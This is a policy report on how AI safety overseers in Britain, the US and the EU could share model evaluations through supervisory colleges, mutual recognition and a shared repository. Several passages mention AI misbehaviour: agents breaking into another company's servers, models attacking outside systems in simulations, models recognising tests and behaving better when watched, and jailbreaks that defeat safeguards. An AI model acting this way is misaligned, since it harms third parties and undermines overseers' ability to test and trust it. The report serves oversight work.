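| Working attacks and jailbreaks | Only members that need them to repeat a test | Not shared |
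| Model weights | Not shared | Not shared |

OpenAI would also have to sign the agreement, because AISI and CAISI test with its consent and can't share its secrets without permission. OpenAI might want something in return, such as fewer repeated tests. If the three core members each tested the same four subjects, OpenAI would have to support 12 tests. The college could reduce that to six by testing each subject once and repeating the two most dangerous ones with a different method.

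The company might also worry that whatever it told AISI would end up in an EU enforcement case. The agreement should therefore either give the company time to fix flaws it discloses voluntarily, if EU law allows that, or let AISI keep some conversations private.

Banking's yearly programme would be too slow to keep up with OpenAI's model releases. The college could set its general priorities once a year and write a short plan for each major model. It would also need an emergency procedure. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, a college could have met the same day and agreed who would question OpenAI and who would warn other potential victims.

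The core would try to agree on a joint assessment of each model, but without a common AI law it could not bind its members. They would have no equivalent of the EBA to settle their disputes, so they would need a good way to handle disagreements.

Suppose AISI finds that a new model attacks outside software in a simulation and considers this dangerous. CAISI thinks that the model recognised the simulation and would behave better in reality. The college would write down:

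- each member's conclusion and how confident it is
- the tests behind it, with the model version, safeguards and time allowed
- what result would change each member's mind
- who will run that test, and by what date

Each member would write its own part of the report, which the chair could not edit, and OpenAI could add a reply. The college would publish a version without secrets when the model came out, and each overseer would then act under its own law. If a warning from AISI turned out to be right, everyone could see that the college had received it and who had rejected it.

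### Free riding, leaks and withdrawal

Members may be tempted to let others do the testing. Suppose an overseer uses resources worth 2 to run each test, and the results are worth 1 to every core member that sees them. A test is worth running because three members together gain 3 from it, but no member would put in 2 by itself to gain 1. The table shows one member's payoff if the other two each run a test.

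| Who sees the results | Member runs a test | Member runs none |
|---|---|---|
| Every core member | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Only members that run a test | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |

If everyone sees the results, each member does better by not testing, and the college may end up with no tests. Requiring members to contribute before they see results makes testing the better choice, as long as the others test too. The rule would need an exception for urgent dangers, because withholding a warning could hurt people who had no part in their government's decision not to contribute. It also wouldn't guarantee good work, since a member could run a low-effort test to keep its place. The core could discourage this by reviewing each member's contribution once a year.

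Leaks are a reason to keep the core small. If each member had an independent 2% chance of leaking something important in a year, a group of three would have about a 6% chance of a leak, and a group of 20 about 33%. The Basel Committee suggests rules that an AI college could adopt. Under these rules, a member would use confidential information only for supervision, ask the original source before passing it on, and tell that source promptly if a court or law forced it to disclose anything. The college could also mark each member's copy of a document differently so that it could trace a leak. These measures would not stop a government from using a hacking technique it learned from the college, so the core should share working attacks only with members that need them.

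A government that withdraws would do more damage, especially the American one. The EU's banking rules require colleges to plan for a member's departure, and an AI college could require 30 days' notice and let the remaining members keep the evidence they already have. AISI would take over as chair, with a full copy of the files. Each overseer should also keep its own agreement with OpenAI, so it wouldn't lose access if the college dissolved.

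The US government could still forbid OpenAI to show its next model to foreigners. The AI Office could demand evidence if OpenAI wanted to sell the model in Europe, but AISI would have only its old files and whatever the company was still free to share. A college could have told AISI about the White House's request in September 2026 before Politico did, and given British officials a regular place to object, but it could not have given them access to the model.

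## Accepting another overseer's evaluation

An overseer can avoid repeating an evaluation by accepting one that another overseer has already done, without joining a supervisory college or following a lead supervisor. Regulators call this reliance, or mutual recognition when each side accepts the other's work. Reading a report takes far fewer resources than testing a model, but the more fully an overseer accepts the report, the more it depends on work it didn't supervise.

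| Degree | What the overseer does | Example | If the other overseer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Weighs another's result alongside its own work | The AI Office reads an AISI report before planning its own test | Its own test may reveal the mistake |
| Substitution | Uses another's result in place of its own test | Twelve US states accept five states' examination of a money transfer company | It adopts the mistake |
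| Equivalence | Treats compliance with another's rule as compliance with its own | A state counts a report to a federal agency as a report to the state | It also inherits weak enforcement and later changes to the rule |

Any overseer that can obtain a report can use it as evidence. Substitution requires the overseer to have some freedom in how it carries out its duty. Equivalence normally requires a statute, because officials can't excuse a company from a legal duty on their own authority.

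### How the state clauses work

California, New York and Illinois each let a developer meet some of its state duties by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the three steps that their "interoperability" clauses share:

1. The state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter.
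2. The developer declares to the agency that it will rely on that standard.
3. The state treats the developer as compliant as long as it meets the federal standard. A breach of the federal standard becomes a breach of state law.

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents to CAISI within 48 hours, and New York designated that law. A developer that declared it would rely on the federal law and then reported after 60 hours would violate New York law, even though New York's own deadline is 72 hours. The developer would have a single reporting procedure but one day less to report.

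The California, New York and Illinois clauses differ in their details, according to the texts from Counsel Stack, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, respectively.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Agency may designate a standard by regulation | Agency may designate a standard by regulation | Agency "shall" designate a standard on its website |
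| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, measures against catastrophic risk, and third-party audits |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard |
| Copies of federal incident reports | Not required | Sent to the state at the same time | Not required |
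| If the standard stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |

New York's rule on copies solves a problem that the other two states don't address. If a developer reported an incident only to the federal government, California's emergency office might not hear about it unless a federal agency passed the report on. The office could then leave the incident out of its yearly summary. Sending New York a copy takes the developer almost no effort.

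Wilson Sonsini calls the Illinois clause broader than California's and New York's, since it can replace duties on safety frameworks and audits as well as incident reports. It is also harder to use, because a federal standard has to meet all of its conditions at once. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that only Illinois requires the federal standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. A federal law with excellent reporting rules but no audits could therefore replace the incident reports required by California and New York, but not those required by Illinois.

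The federal audits would also have to cover incident reporting. Illinois's audit covers compliance with a different section of the Act, on frameworks and transparency. On a literal reading of the clause, Congress would have to require more auditing than Illinois does.

No state appears to have designated a federal standard so far. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page where developers file their reports, listed none in May 2026. In September, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step and noted that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. When Illinois's law takes effect, it will require the state's agency to designate a standard even if none qualifies.

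The White House's voluntary testing framework is unlikely to qualify under these clauses, because its terms are secret and the executive order behind it concerns early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, not incident reports. A published voluntary document could qualify, because the clauses accept federal guidance that merely "states" a standard. If a developer chose to rely on such guidance, the guidance would become enforceable under state law, even though the federal government could not enforce it.

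A suitable federal rule may take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had not settled which incidents companies must report.

The clauses may also help the states keep their laws. A court can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress never expressly overrode state law. Morrison Foerster argues that this is less likely when the state already lets companies follow the federal rule.

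### What OpenAI asked California to accept

OpenAI proposed a much wider form of equivalence while California's legislature was still debating SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to letting CAISI evaluate its models.

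Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate and inconsistent requirements. He added that national bodies can run tests that a state can't, because these require sensitive information and national security expertise. He was probably right about testing. But California wanted developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and an agreement to let CAISI test a model doesn't necessarily produce either. His argument applied better to the bill as it stood that August, when it also required outside evaluation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, legislators added that requirement in July 2025 and later removed it.

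OpenAI's proposal also rewarded a developer for signing an agreement, regardless of the test results. CSIS reports that by June 2026, CAISI had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Under the proposal, all five could have counted as compliant in California even if a model had done badly in testing.

The EU code would have been a better substitute, since CSIS found that the EU's rules reach further than those of any US state. But a developer would have sent its detailed reports to the AI Office in Brussels, with no guarantee that California would see them.

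California accepted little of this. SB 53 recognises only federal standards, only for incident reports, and only while the developer meets them. A year after the letter, OpenAI was asking the state for more regulation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

California may soon set requirements that no existing federal programme could fully replace. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations for independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. If these became law, a federal incident reporting rule would satisfy only a small part of California's requirements.

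### Does acceptance favour the weakest standard?

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called OpenAI's letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage". In regulatory arbitrage, a company chooses whichever rules suit it best. If overseers accept one another's rules without conditions, a developer can follow the easiest set everywhere.

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, because they prefer a single way of working.

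Unconditionally accepting another overseer's rule can weaken a standard that companies would otherwise have followed everywhere. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. If neither state accepts the other's rule, a developer that wants one procedure will report to both within 72 hours. If New York accepted California's rule as equivalent, the same developer could take 15 days in both states.

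The state clauses guard against this by requiring the federal rule to be substantially equivalent or stricter. California could accept a federal deadline of 15 days, but New York and Illinois should reject it. The protection depends on how an agency interprets "substantially", and an understaffed agency might be tempted to interpret it loosely.

If an overseer accepts test results from any of several evaluators, the developer has a reason to hire the least thorough one. The overseer can prevent this by naming the evaluators whose work it accepts, or by choosing the evaluator for the developer.

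### When an overseer can reuse a test result

An overseer can use another overseer's result to answer its own question only if both care about the same model under the same conditions. Five conditions matter most.

| Condition | How a difference can mislead | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An update can add an ability or remove a flaw | An identifier for the exact weights |
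| Safeguards | A model may refuse a task with safeguards on and complete it with them off | Which safeguards were active |
| Tools | Internet access or helper agents can turn a failure into a success | Every tool, and the instructions for using it |
| Effort to draw out the ability | A rushed tester may miss what a patient attacker would find | Time, computing power, number of attempts and prompting methods |
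| Scoring | Two testers may count success differently | The success criteria and the results of every run |

Instructions can matter as much as tools. GPT-6 Astra took far fewer malicious actions once AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

Two overseers can report very different results for the same model because they score it differently. Suppose a model solves each challenge in a hacking test in 10% of attempts. One institute allows one attempt per challenge and reports a success rate of 10%. Another allows ten attempts and counts a challenge as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the model fails all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the second institute reports about 65%. Both numbers are correct, but an overseer that compared them without reading the methods might conclude that the model had greatly improved.

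Even with matching conditions, an overseer can accept evidence of a dangerous ability fairly readily, but should check how much effort went into a reassuring result. If AISI shows that a model can break into a network, a weaker test elsewhere can't prove otherwise. But if AISI fails to get the model to break in, a better-equipped tester might still succeed.

The number of runs matters for the same reason. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After fifty runs without misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

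The International Network has begun to agree on how to make results comparable. In February 2026, its members agreed on principles for reproducibility, transparency and test objectives, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They did not settle what information evaluators should share or how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model.

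The Network followed this with its first guidance document, which its members discussed in Seoul in July. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers four subjects:

- defining the objective of a test and choosing suitable benchmarks
- keeping results comparable, both when the model produces its answers and when the tester scores them
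- repeatedly improving the attempt to draw out a model's abilities
- keeping logs and finding errors in the test itself

Three members have published their own answers to questions the Network left open. Singapore's institute recommends using realistic test environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

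Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive details such as chemical, biological or cyber test data and information about jailbreaks. Publishing these details could help attackers or let developers train on the test questions. Another overseer may need them to decide whether to trust the result, however, so institutes would have to share them privately.

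Overseers still lack a common test. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in June 2026 that there were no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical and biological abilities. The Network plans more guidance, especially on AI agents, which matter most for long hacking tasks.

Overseers could more easily agree on a common format for reports. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) proposed that every evaluation summary state the model version, the evaluators' access, their methods for drawing out abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then use the summary to decide whether the evaluation met the regulator's own threshold. Christoph warned that without a common structure, a developer could have to prepare a different package for each of five countries.

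Christoph's proposal requires much less trust than mutual recognition because each overseer can still reject a result. It also lets evaluators keep their own methods. The format should list safeguards and tools separately too, because two evaluators with "black-box" access to the same model can still test it under very different conditions.

### Chemicals, medical devices and aircraft

The largest scheme for sharing safety tests covers chemicals. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have had to accept one another's chemical safety data under Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in Japan tests whether a pesticide harms fish, regulators in France can't require the manufacturer to repeat the study just because it was done abroad. Several countries outside the OECD, including Brazil, India and Singapore, have joined.

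The laboratory has to follow the OECD's test guidelines, which number about 150, and its principles of good laboratory practice. Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country, and experts from other countries periodically review the inspectors. The system covers only data, and each government makes its own decision, so France could ban the pesticide based on the same study that led Japan to approve it.

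In 2019 the OECD estimated that its work on chemical safety saved governments and companies about €309 million a year, up from its 2010 estimate of about €150 million. Avoided tests account for most of this sum. The rest comes from other parts of the OECD's chemicals programme, though people often attribute the whole sum to mutual acceptance. The OECD runs the mutual acceptance system itself, and its estimate depends on how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated.

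AI overseers could copy the separation of data from decisions and the checks on inspectors, but they have nothing like the 150 guidelines. A developer can also change a model between one country's test and the next, a problem chemical regulators don't have because a pesticide is the same molecule in Japan and France.

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share factory inspections instead of test data. They piloted the program from 2014 and began full operation in 2017. An independent auditing organisation visits a manufacturer and checks its quality controls against the requirements of all five countries. Each three-year cycle consists of a full audit and then two yearly checks. If the auditors find a failure of the worst grade, or more than two of the next grade, they must alert the regulators within five working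 days.

Regulators rely on the same audit report to different degrees. Canada has required these audits for all but the lowest-risk devices since 2019. The US regulator accepts a report in place of a routine inspection, but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. The EU only observes the programme, but the bodies that certify devices there can consider a report when planning their own audits. AI overseers could likewise share one evaluation without agreeing on how much weight to give it.

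Aviation shows how relying on another regulator's evaluation can fail. The country where a company designs an aircraft normally certifies it, and other countries approve it after a shorter review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, accepted it soon after. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

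Nine other aviation authorities joined the FAA and NASA in reviewing the certification. They found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, partly because Boeing's documents did not fully reflect later changes to the software. Authorities that had relied on the FAA had therefore relied on an inadequate assessment.

Other aviation regulators relied less on the FAA's evaluation of the Boeing 737 MAX after its two fatal crashes. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, while the FAA still considered it safe to fly. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. After the FAA cleared the repaired aircraft on 18 November 2020, EASA completed its own review, including its own test flights, and cleared the aircraft 70 days later with slightly different conditions. China did not clear it until December 2021.

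EASA could do this because it still had its own engineers and test pilots. An AI overseer that accepted every result from abroad would eventually lose the staff it needed to check them. Each overseer should keep enough expertise to run some tests itself. It should also require the developer to tell every overseer relying on an evaluation when the model changes or the original evaluator lacked important information.

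### Should the AI Office repeat AISI's cyber test?

Suppose AISI tests the hacking ability of a new model shortly before release. The developer then puts the model on the European market, and the AI Office has to decide whether to repeat the test. AISI reported three findings:

| AISI's finding | Does it answer the AI Office's question? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards off, the model broke into a simulated company network in 7 of 10 runs | Yes: the weights are unchanged | Accept |
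| With safeguards on, testers found two jailbreaks in a week, which the developer says it has fixed | No: the safeguards have changed | Retest |
| The model attacked no computers outside the target network in 200 runs | Partly: there were too few runs | Add runs |

The AI Office first has to get the full report. AISI may need the developer's permission to share it, but the developer should have a copy, and the Office can require documents from the developer. The Office can run its own evaluation of a model when documents don't settle whether the developer is complying. A sufficiently detailed AISI report might settle part of that question, and the Office could then skip some of the tests without a special agreement with Britain. It would still be responsible for the decision if AISI turned out to be wrong.

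The network result comes from only ten runs, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Even at 35%, the model can break into company networks, and the developer needs strong safeguards. A more exact figure would not change what the AI Office does next, so it has no reason to repeat those runs.

The jailbreak result is out of date. The AI Office needs to know whether Europeans can get round the safeguards on the version they can buy. It can start by trying AISI's two jailbreaks, which might take a day, and then spend several days looking for new ones. If the repairs block only the exact wording AISI used, it should ask the developer for a more general fix.

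Even with the 200 clean runs, the true attack rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Suppose the AI Office wants to rule out a rate above 1%, which takes about 300 clean runs. If it can match all five of AISI's conditions, it can combine the results and needs only about 100 more. A single attack in those runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the AI Office would have to investigate. If it can't match the conditions, it has to do all 300 runs itself.

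Before adding runs, the AI Office should check AISI's logs for signs that the model suspected it was in a simulation. If it often suspected this, another 100 runs of the same kind would reveal little about how it behaves in real use. In that case, the Office should build a different simulation and pay for the full 300 runs.

The decision to accept the network result would also change if AISI had failed to break in. Ten failures in a three-day test without helper agents would not show that a determined attacker would fail, so the AI Office would have good reason to test again with more time and better tools.

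The AI Office should record the identifier of the weights and the date for anything it accepts. Its acceptance should lapse when the developer changes the weights or gives the model tools that AISI did not test. AISI should also promise to tell the Office promptly if it finds an error in its own work.

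## Building a shared repository of evaluations

An overseer can reuse another's evaluation only if it knows the evaluation exists and can get the report and logs. A shared repository, a store of evaluation results and documents that several overseers can use under rules about who can see what, would make both easier. An institute that opened in 2028 could look up what others had learned about a model in 2026, and every member could see which dangers nobody had tested for. But a repository also exposes valuable secrets to more people and may make developers more guarded.

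### What one entry must contain

A score is of little use without a record of how it was produced. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on the same general knowledge test: 63.7 and 48.8. The testers had run it with different software. To make results comparable, each entry therefore has to identify the version of the test and the software, as well as the model, safeguards and tools.

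The raw logs, which record each question and answer, can reveal faults that don't appear in a summary. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 published tests on three models and compared the answers one by one. In one test, a model's official record consisted of empty answers that had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. If the same fault occurred in a test of knowledge about biological weapons, a broken connection could make a model appear to lack dangerous knowledge.

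Readers also need to know who ran the test and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had.

Finally, the entry should list everyone who has received it. The tester can then send corrections to everyone on the list, and overseers can see whether they are working from the same evidence.

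The table shows a complete entry. **The developer, the model and all the results are invented.**

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Corvus 3, from Northgate AI; weights identifier 9f3c-a71e; received 8 February 2027 |
| Dates | Tested 10–19 February 2027; model released 2 March |
| Configuration | Cyber safeguards off; no internet; command line and up to four helper agents; 20 hours per attempt |
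| Test version | Company Network B, version 1.4, run with Inspect; AISI keeps the task files |
| Result | Broke into the finance server in 9 of 30 attempts (30%; 95% range 15% to 49%) |
| Scoring | Success means copying a marked file; software checked each attempt, and two people reviewed the logs |
| Raw logs | 30 files at AISI, with a hash for each |
| Who ran it | AISI staff, with public money; Northgate supplied access and could request redactions of trade secrets, but made none |
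| Known limits | No human defenders; the model mentioned a possible simulation in 12 attempts; server faults ended three attempts early, and AISI counted them as failures |
| Who has it | CAISI and the AI Office: full entry, 22 February. Northgate: results, 24 February. Other Network institutes: summary, 3 March |
| Corrections | Version 1 reported 10 successes. One relied on a password that AISI had left in the task by mistake. AISI told all recipients on 26 February |

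Suppose the AI Office opens this entry in April, after Northgate has updated Corvus 3 without changing its name. The new weights have a different identifier, so the Office knows the result describes an earlier model. If the Office disagrees with how AISI scored the three attempts that ended early, it can leave them out and get a success rate of 9 of 27, or 33%.

Overseers should open an entry in the repository when a test starts and add the results later. If they only filed finished reports, they might publish the alarming results and forget the dull ones, and readers would overestimate how dangerous models are. An entry that stays empty for months would also prompt someone to ask what happened to the test.

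### What already exists

No existing scheme holds confidential evaluations from several overseers, but five do some of what such a repository would do. In the table, the figures for the Hiroshima framework come from the OECD's list of reports as of 30 November 2026, and those for Every Eval Ever come from Batzner and colleagues.

| Scheme | Who contributes | How much it holds | Confidential results |
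|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that volunteer | 60 reports, 35 of them from 2026 | Not allowed |
| Every Eval Ever | Researchers and others who build or run tests | More than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models | Not included |
| Inspect logs | Anyone who uses the software | No common store | Each user decides |
| EU single entry point | Companies reporting cyber or data incidents | Nothing yet | Would carry incident reports, not evaluations |
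| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Developers that signed it | Unknown | Shared among developers |

The Hiroshima framework is the most official. The G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 and asked the OECD to create a way of reporting on it. Organisations answer questions on seven themes, such as how they identify risks and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers in full without checking them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea have filed reports.

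These reports describe organisations' practices more than individual models. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and often failed to distinguish current practices from planned ones. A second version of the reporting framework, launched in May 2026, adds tick-box answers to make reports easier to compare, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Bogen and colleagues warn that companies may resist closer comparison that would expose their weaknesses.

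The framework could still save some work. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a study by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, which found that 80% of the new version's questions concern topics the EU's rules also cover. Of those questions, 58% aligned strongly or partially with the EU's requirements, so a developer could reuse its EU evidence for about 46% of all the questions in the report.

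Every Eval Ever has the best format for test results. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they tested, the settings and the scores, and a separate file can hold every question and answer. But contributors can leave most fields blank and often do. The service or software that ran the model is missing from 98% of the rows. Batzner and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. Overseers could be stricter, since they would be recording their own tests. They would probably also have to add fields for safeguards, secrecy and recipients.

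Inspect is UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect logs record the task, the model, the settings, each answer and its score. The software saves logs on the user's own system by default, so overseers who use it have a common format but still need a shared place to store their logs. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that reads a log's header without the questions and answers. An overseer could use it to share the settings with many others and the full log with a few. Every Eval Ever can convert Inspect logs to its own format.

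### The EU's single entry point

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 included a single portal for reporting cyber and data incidents. The law firm Taylor Wessing sums up the idea as "report once, share many", meaning that a company would file one report and the portal would pass it to each authority entitled to it. Taylor Wessing lists six EU laws that the portal would cover, including the GDPR and DORA but not the AI Act. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), asked for the AI Act to be included and for one template across all the laws.

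France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed even the narrower plan. In their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), they warned in March that collecting 27 countries' weaknesses in one place would create a serious security risk. They also argued that a portal failure could interrupt reporting everywhere, and that companies trust the national response teams that help them during an attack. They proposed a website that would direct companies to the right authority and store no reports.

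On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council wants to replace the single portal with one entry point in each country and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations could not begin because the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position.

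A frontier developer therefore can't use the portal today, and under current plans it would still have to report separately to the AI Office. The dispute also suggests that a central store of AI evaluations would be hard to agree on, because six of these governments refused to put their incident reports in one place even though they all share a legal system and a cybersecurity agency.

### One store or an index

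Overseers could share an index instead of keeping the files in a central store. Each entry would list the model, the danger tested for, the date of the test and the overseer that holds the files. A reader would request the files from that overseer. The index would also contain a hash of each file, so the reader could check that nobody had altered it since the test.

A central store might reduce the average number of files stolen. Suppose eight overseers each hold 50 confidential files, and each has a 2% chance per year of a theft that exposes all of its files. Thieves would get an average of eight files a year. If the overseers moved all 400 files to a better-guarded store with a 1% annual chance of such a theft, the average would fall to four. But a single theft would then expose all 400 files, whereas a thief would have to break into all eight separate stores to get them all. If the overseers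 also kept their own copies, the central store would add to the risk.

For ordinary test results, the lower average loss might justify a common store. For unfixed flaws and working jailbreaks, one huge loss would be much worse than several small ones, because developers couldn't fix everything at once. Overseers should therefore keep only public or mildly sensitive material in a common store and use an index for confidential files.

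An index depends on each holder's continued cooperation. If the US government left, readers could no longer get the files CAISI held. Members could reduce this risk by depositing an encrypted copy with another overseer and dividing the key between two more, who would use it only in circumstances everyone had agreed on in advance. The copy would have to leave out classified material.

### Who can see an entry

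*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the most detailed proposal on access. It considers what the two institutes should share with the rest of the International Network. Thurnherr asks whether the information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone misuse AI or build more capable models. The last column of the table adapts the answers to a repository.

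| Information | Thurnherr's advice | Access in a repository |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an incident | Share by default | All members |
| Results of pre-release tests, after release; detailed test methods; forecasts of AI abilities | Decide case by case | Summary for all members, details on request |
| Results before release; detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Don't share with the whole Network by default | Named overseers that have signed an agreement |
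| Model weights and training secrets | Don't share with the whole Network by default | Not stored |

In the invented entry, only CAISI and the AI Office received AISI's result before Corvus 3 went on sale, and the other institutes got a summary the day after. With this timing, most members learn of a danger too late to ask the developer to fix it before launch. AISI should be able to share a result earlier if the danger is urgent.

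Thurnherr expected the advice to need frequent revision, partly because institutes would depend less on companies' goodwill if they gained the power to demand information. The AI Office now has that power, so it can take more risks with a developer's goodwill than AISI can, but it still has to protect trade secrets.

Access could also depend on the subject, since an official who works on pandemics doesn't need a list of unrepaired flaws in banking software. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cybersecurity agencies might be the best recipients of information about hacking, and biosecurity agencies of information about biology.

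Overseers could start with evaluations of models that are already released. These files would be less sensitive, and members could find out whether the format works before using it for an unreleased model.

### Who can correct an entry, and what developers see

Every Eval Ever never alters a record after accepting it. Contributors add a correction or retraction, and the original stays visible. For example, the repository keeps both LLaMA scores, along with the details that explain the difference. Overseers should also leave the original unaltered and visible when they correct or retract a record, because someone may already have made a decision based on it.

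Only the overseer that ran a test should be able to correct its result. Other members and the developer could attach signed comments. If CAISI thought AISI had miscounted and AISI disagreed, readers would see both views and could check the logs. The developer should have a deadline for its comments, perhaps ten days, so that it can't delay an unwelcome entry by disputing it.

A developer should see the results for its own models, since it can spot mistakes in them and has to fix the flaws they reveal. It should also know which overseers can read its answers, because a shared record makes it more honest only if it expects them to compare those answers. But it shouldn't see the test questions or the overseers' discussions about enforcement.

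It is harder to decide whether developers should see one another's entries. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers receive information about risks and safeguards, but only if they contribute some themselves. Commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models would go only to governments. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a private exchange of this kind. The Forum's members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in AI abilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) finds very few public details about how the exchange works and warns that developers may hold back from cooperating on safety for fear of breaking competition law.

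Overseers could avoid most of that problem by writing the warnings themselves. If AISI found a new type of jailbreak in one company's model, it could privately describe the method to the other developers without naming the company or revealing its release plans. Kolt and colleagues' rule would give companies a reason to contribute, but it would need an exception for urgent dangers, as would the similar rule for a college.

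### What can go wrong

Theft is the most obvious danger, and an index only limits the damage. Overseers should also keep model weights and working attacks out of the shared system, record every download, and block any account that suddenly requests hundreds of files. They should delete the details of an attack once nobody needs them to check the fix.

Test questions could also end up in a model's training data. A member might post a log online by mistake, or paste it into a commercial chatbot whose developer trains on users' conversations. The next model could then score well on a test because it had seen the answers, or behave well because it recognised the test. The owner of a test should keep most of the questions private and share only their results. It can also put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data.

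A reserve set of questions would help AISI detect a leak. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 shared questions correctly but only 55 of 100 equally difficult ones that nobody outside AISI has seen. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so AISI should stop relying on the shared set.

Easy access to results may also discourage overseers from doing their own tests. Thurnherr calls this a research "monoculture" and argues that several institutes should examine some results because the field is so new. A repository could also hide the lack of independent testing. If AISI finds no flaw and two other overseers file entries that rely on its work, a hurried reader might count three reassuring tests instead of one.

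Each entry should state whether it reports a new test or relies on an earlier one. When overseers have agreed to repeat an important test, the second tester should file its result before reading the first tester's, so that it is less likely to stop looking for errors as soon as the two results match.

Freedom-of-information laws create a different risk, because a journalist or a rival company could ask a government for the files it holds. These laws usually exempt trade secrets and national security information, but the exemptions differ between countries, and a court may interpret them narrowly. If five governments hold a copy, the requester has five chances to get it. An index reduces this risk because fewer governments hold the full file. Members should also promise to consult the original tester before they release anything, although a court could still order the release. Legislators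 can write a specific exemption, as California did for incident reports under SB 53. Since the public has a fair claim to know about dangerous products, the tester should also prepare, from the start, a version without secrets.

### Would developers tell overseers less?

A developer may stop confiding in AISI if every other overseer will read what it says. Thurnherr warns that companies could withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely, especially if the institute has no power to demand it or doesn't know what to ask for.

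Some indirect evidence supports this. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail in their Hiroshima reports, even though they have the staff to give more. But those reports are public, so the effect should be weaker in a confidential repository. Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, even competitors have promised to share sensitive information in a small group with a narrow purpose, but outsiders can't tell how much they share.

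Suppose a shared repository exposes four contradictory answers a year that overseers would otherwise have missed, but leads developers to volunteer ten fewer early warnings. It does more good than harm only if exposing a contradiction is worth more than 2.5 warnings. Nobody has measured these numbers, but a warning may well be worth more than exposing a contradiction, because it can alert overseers to a danger they didn't know to test for.

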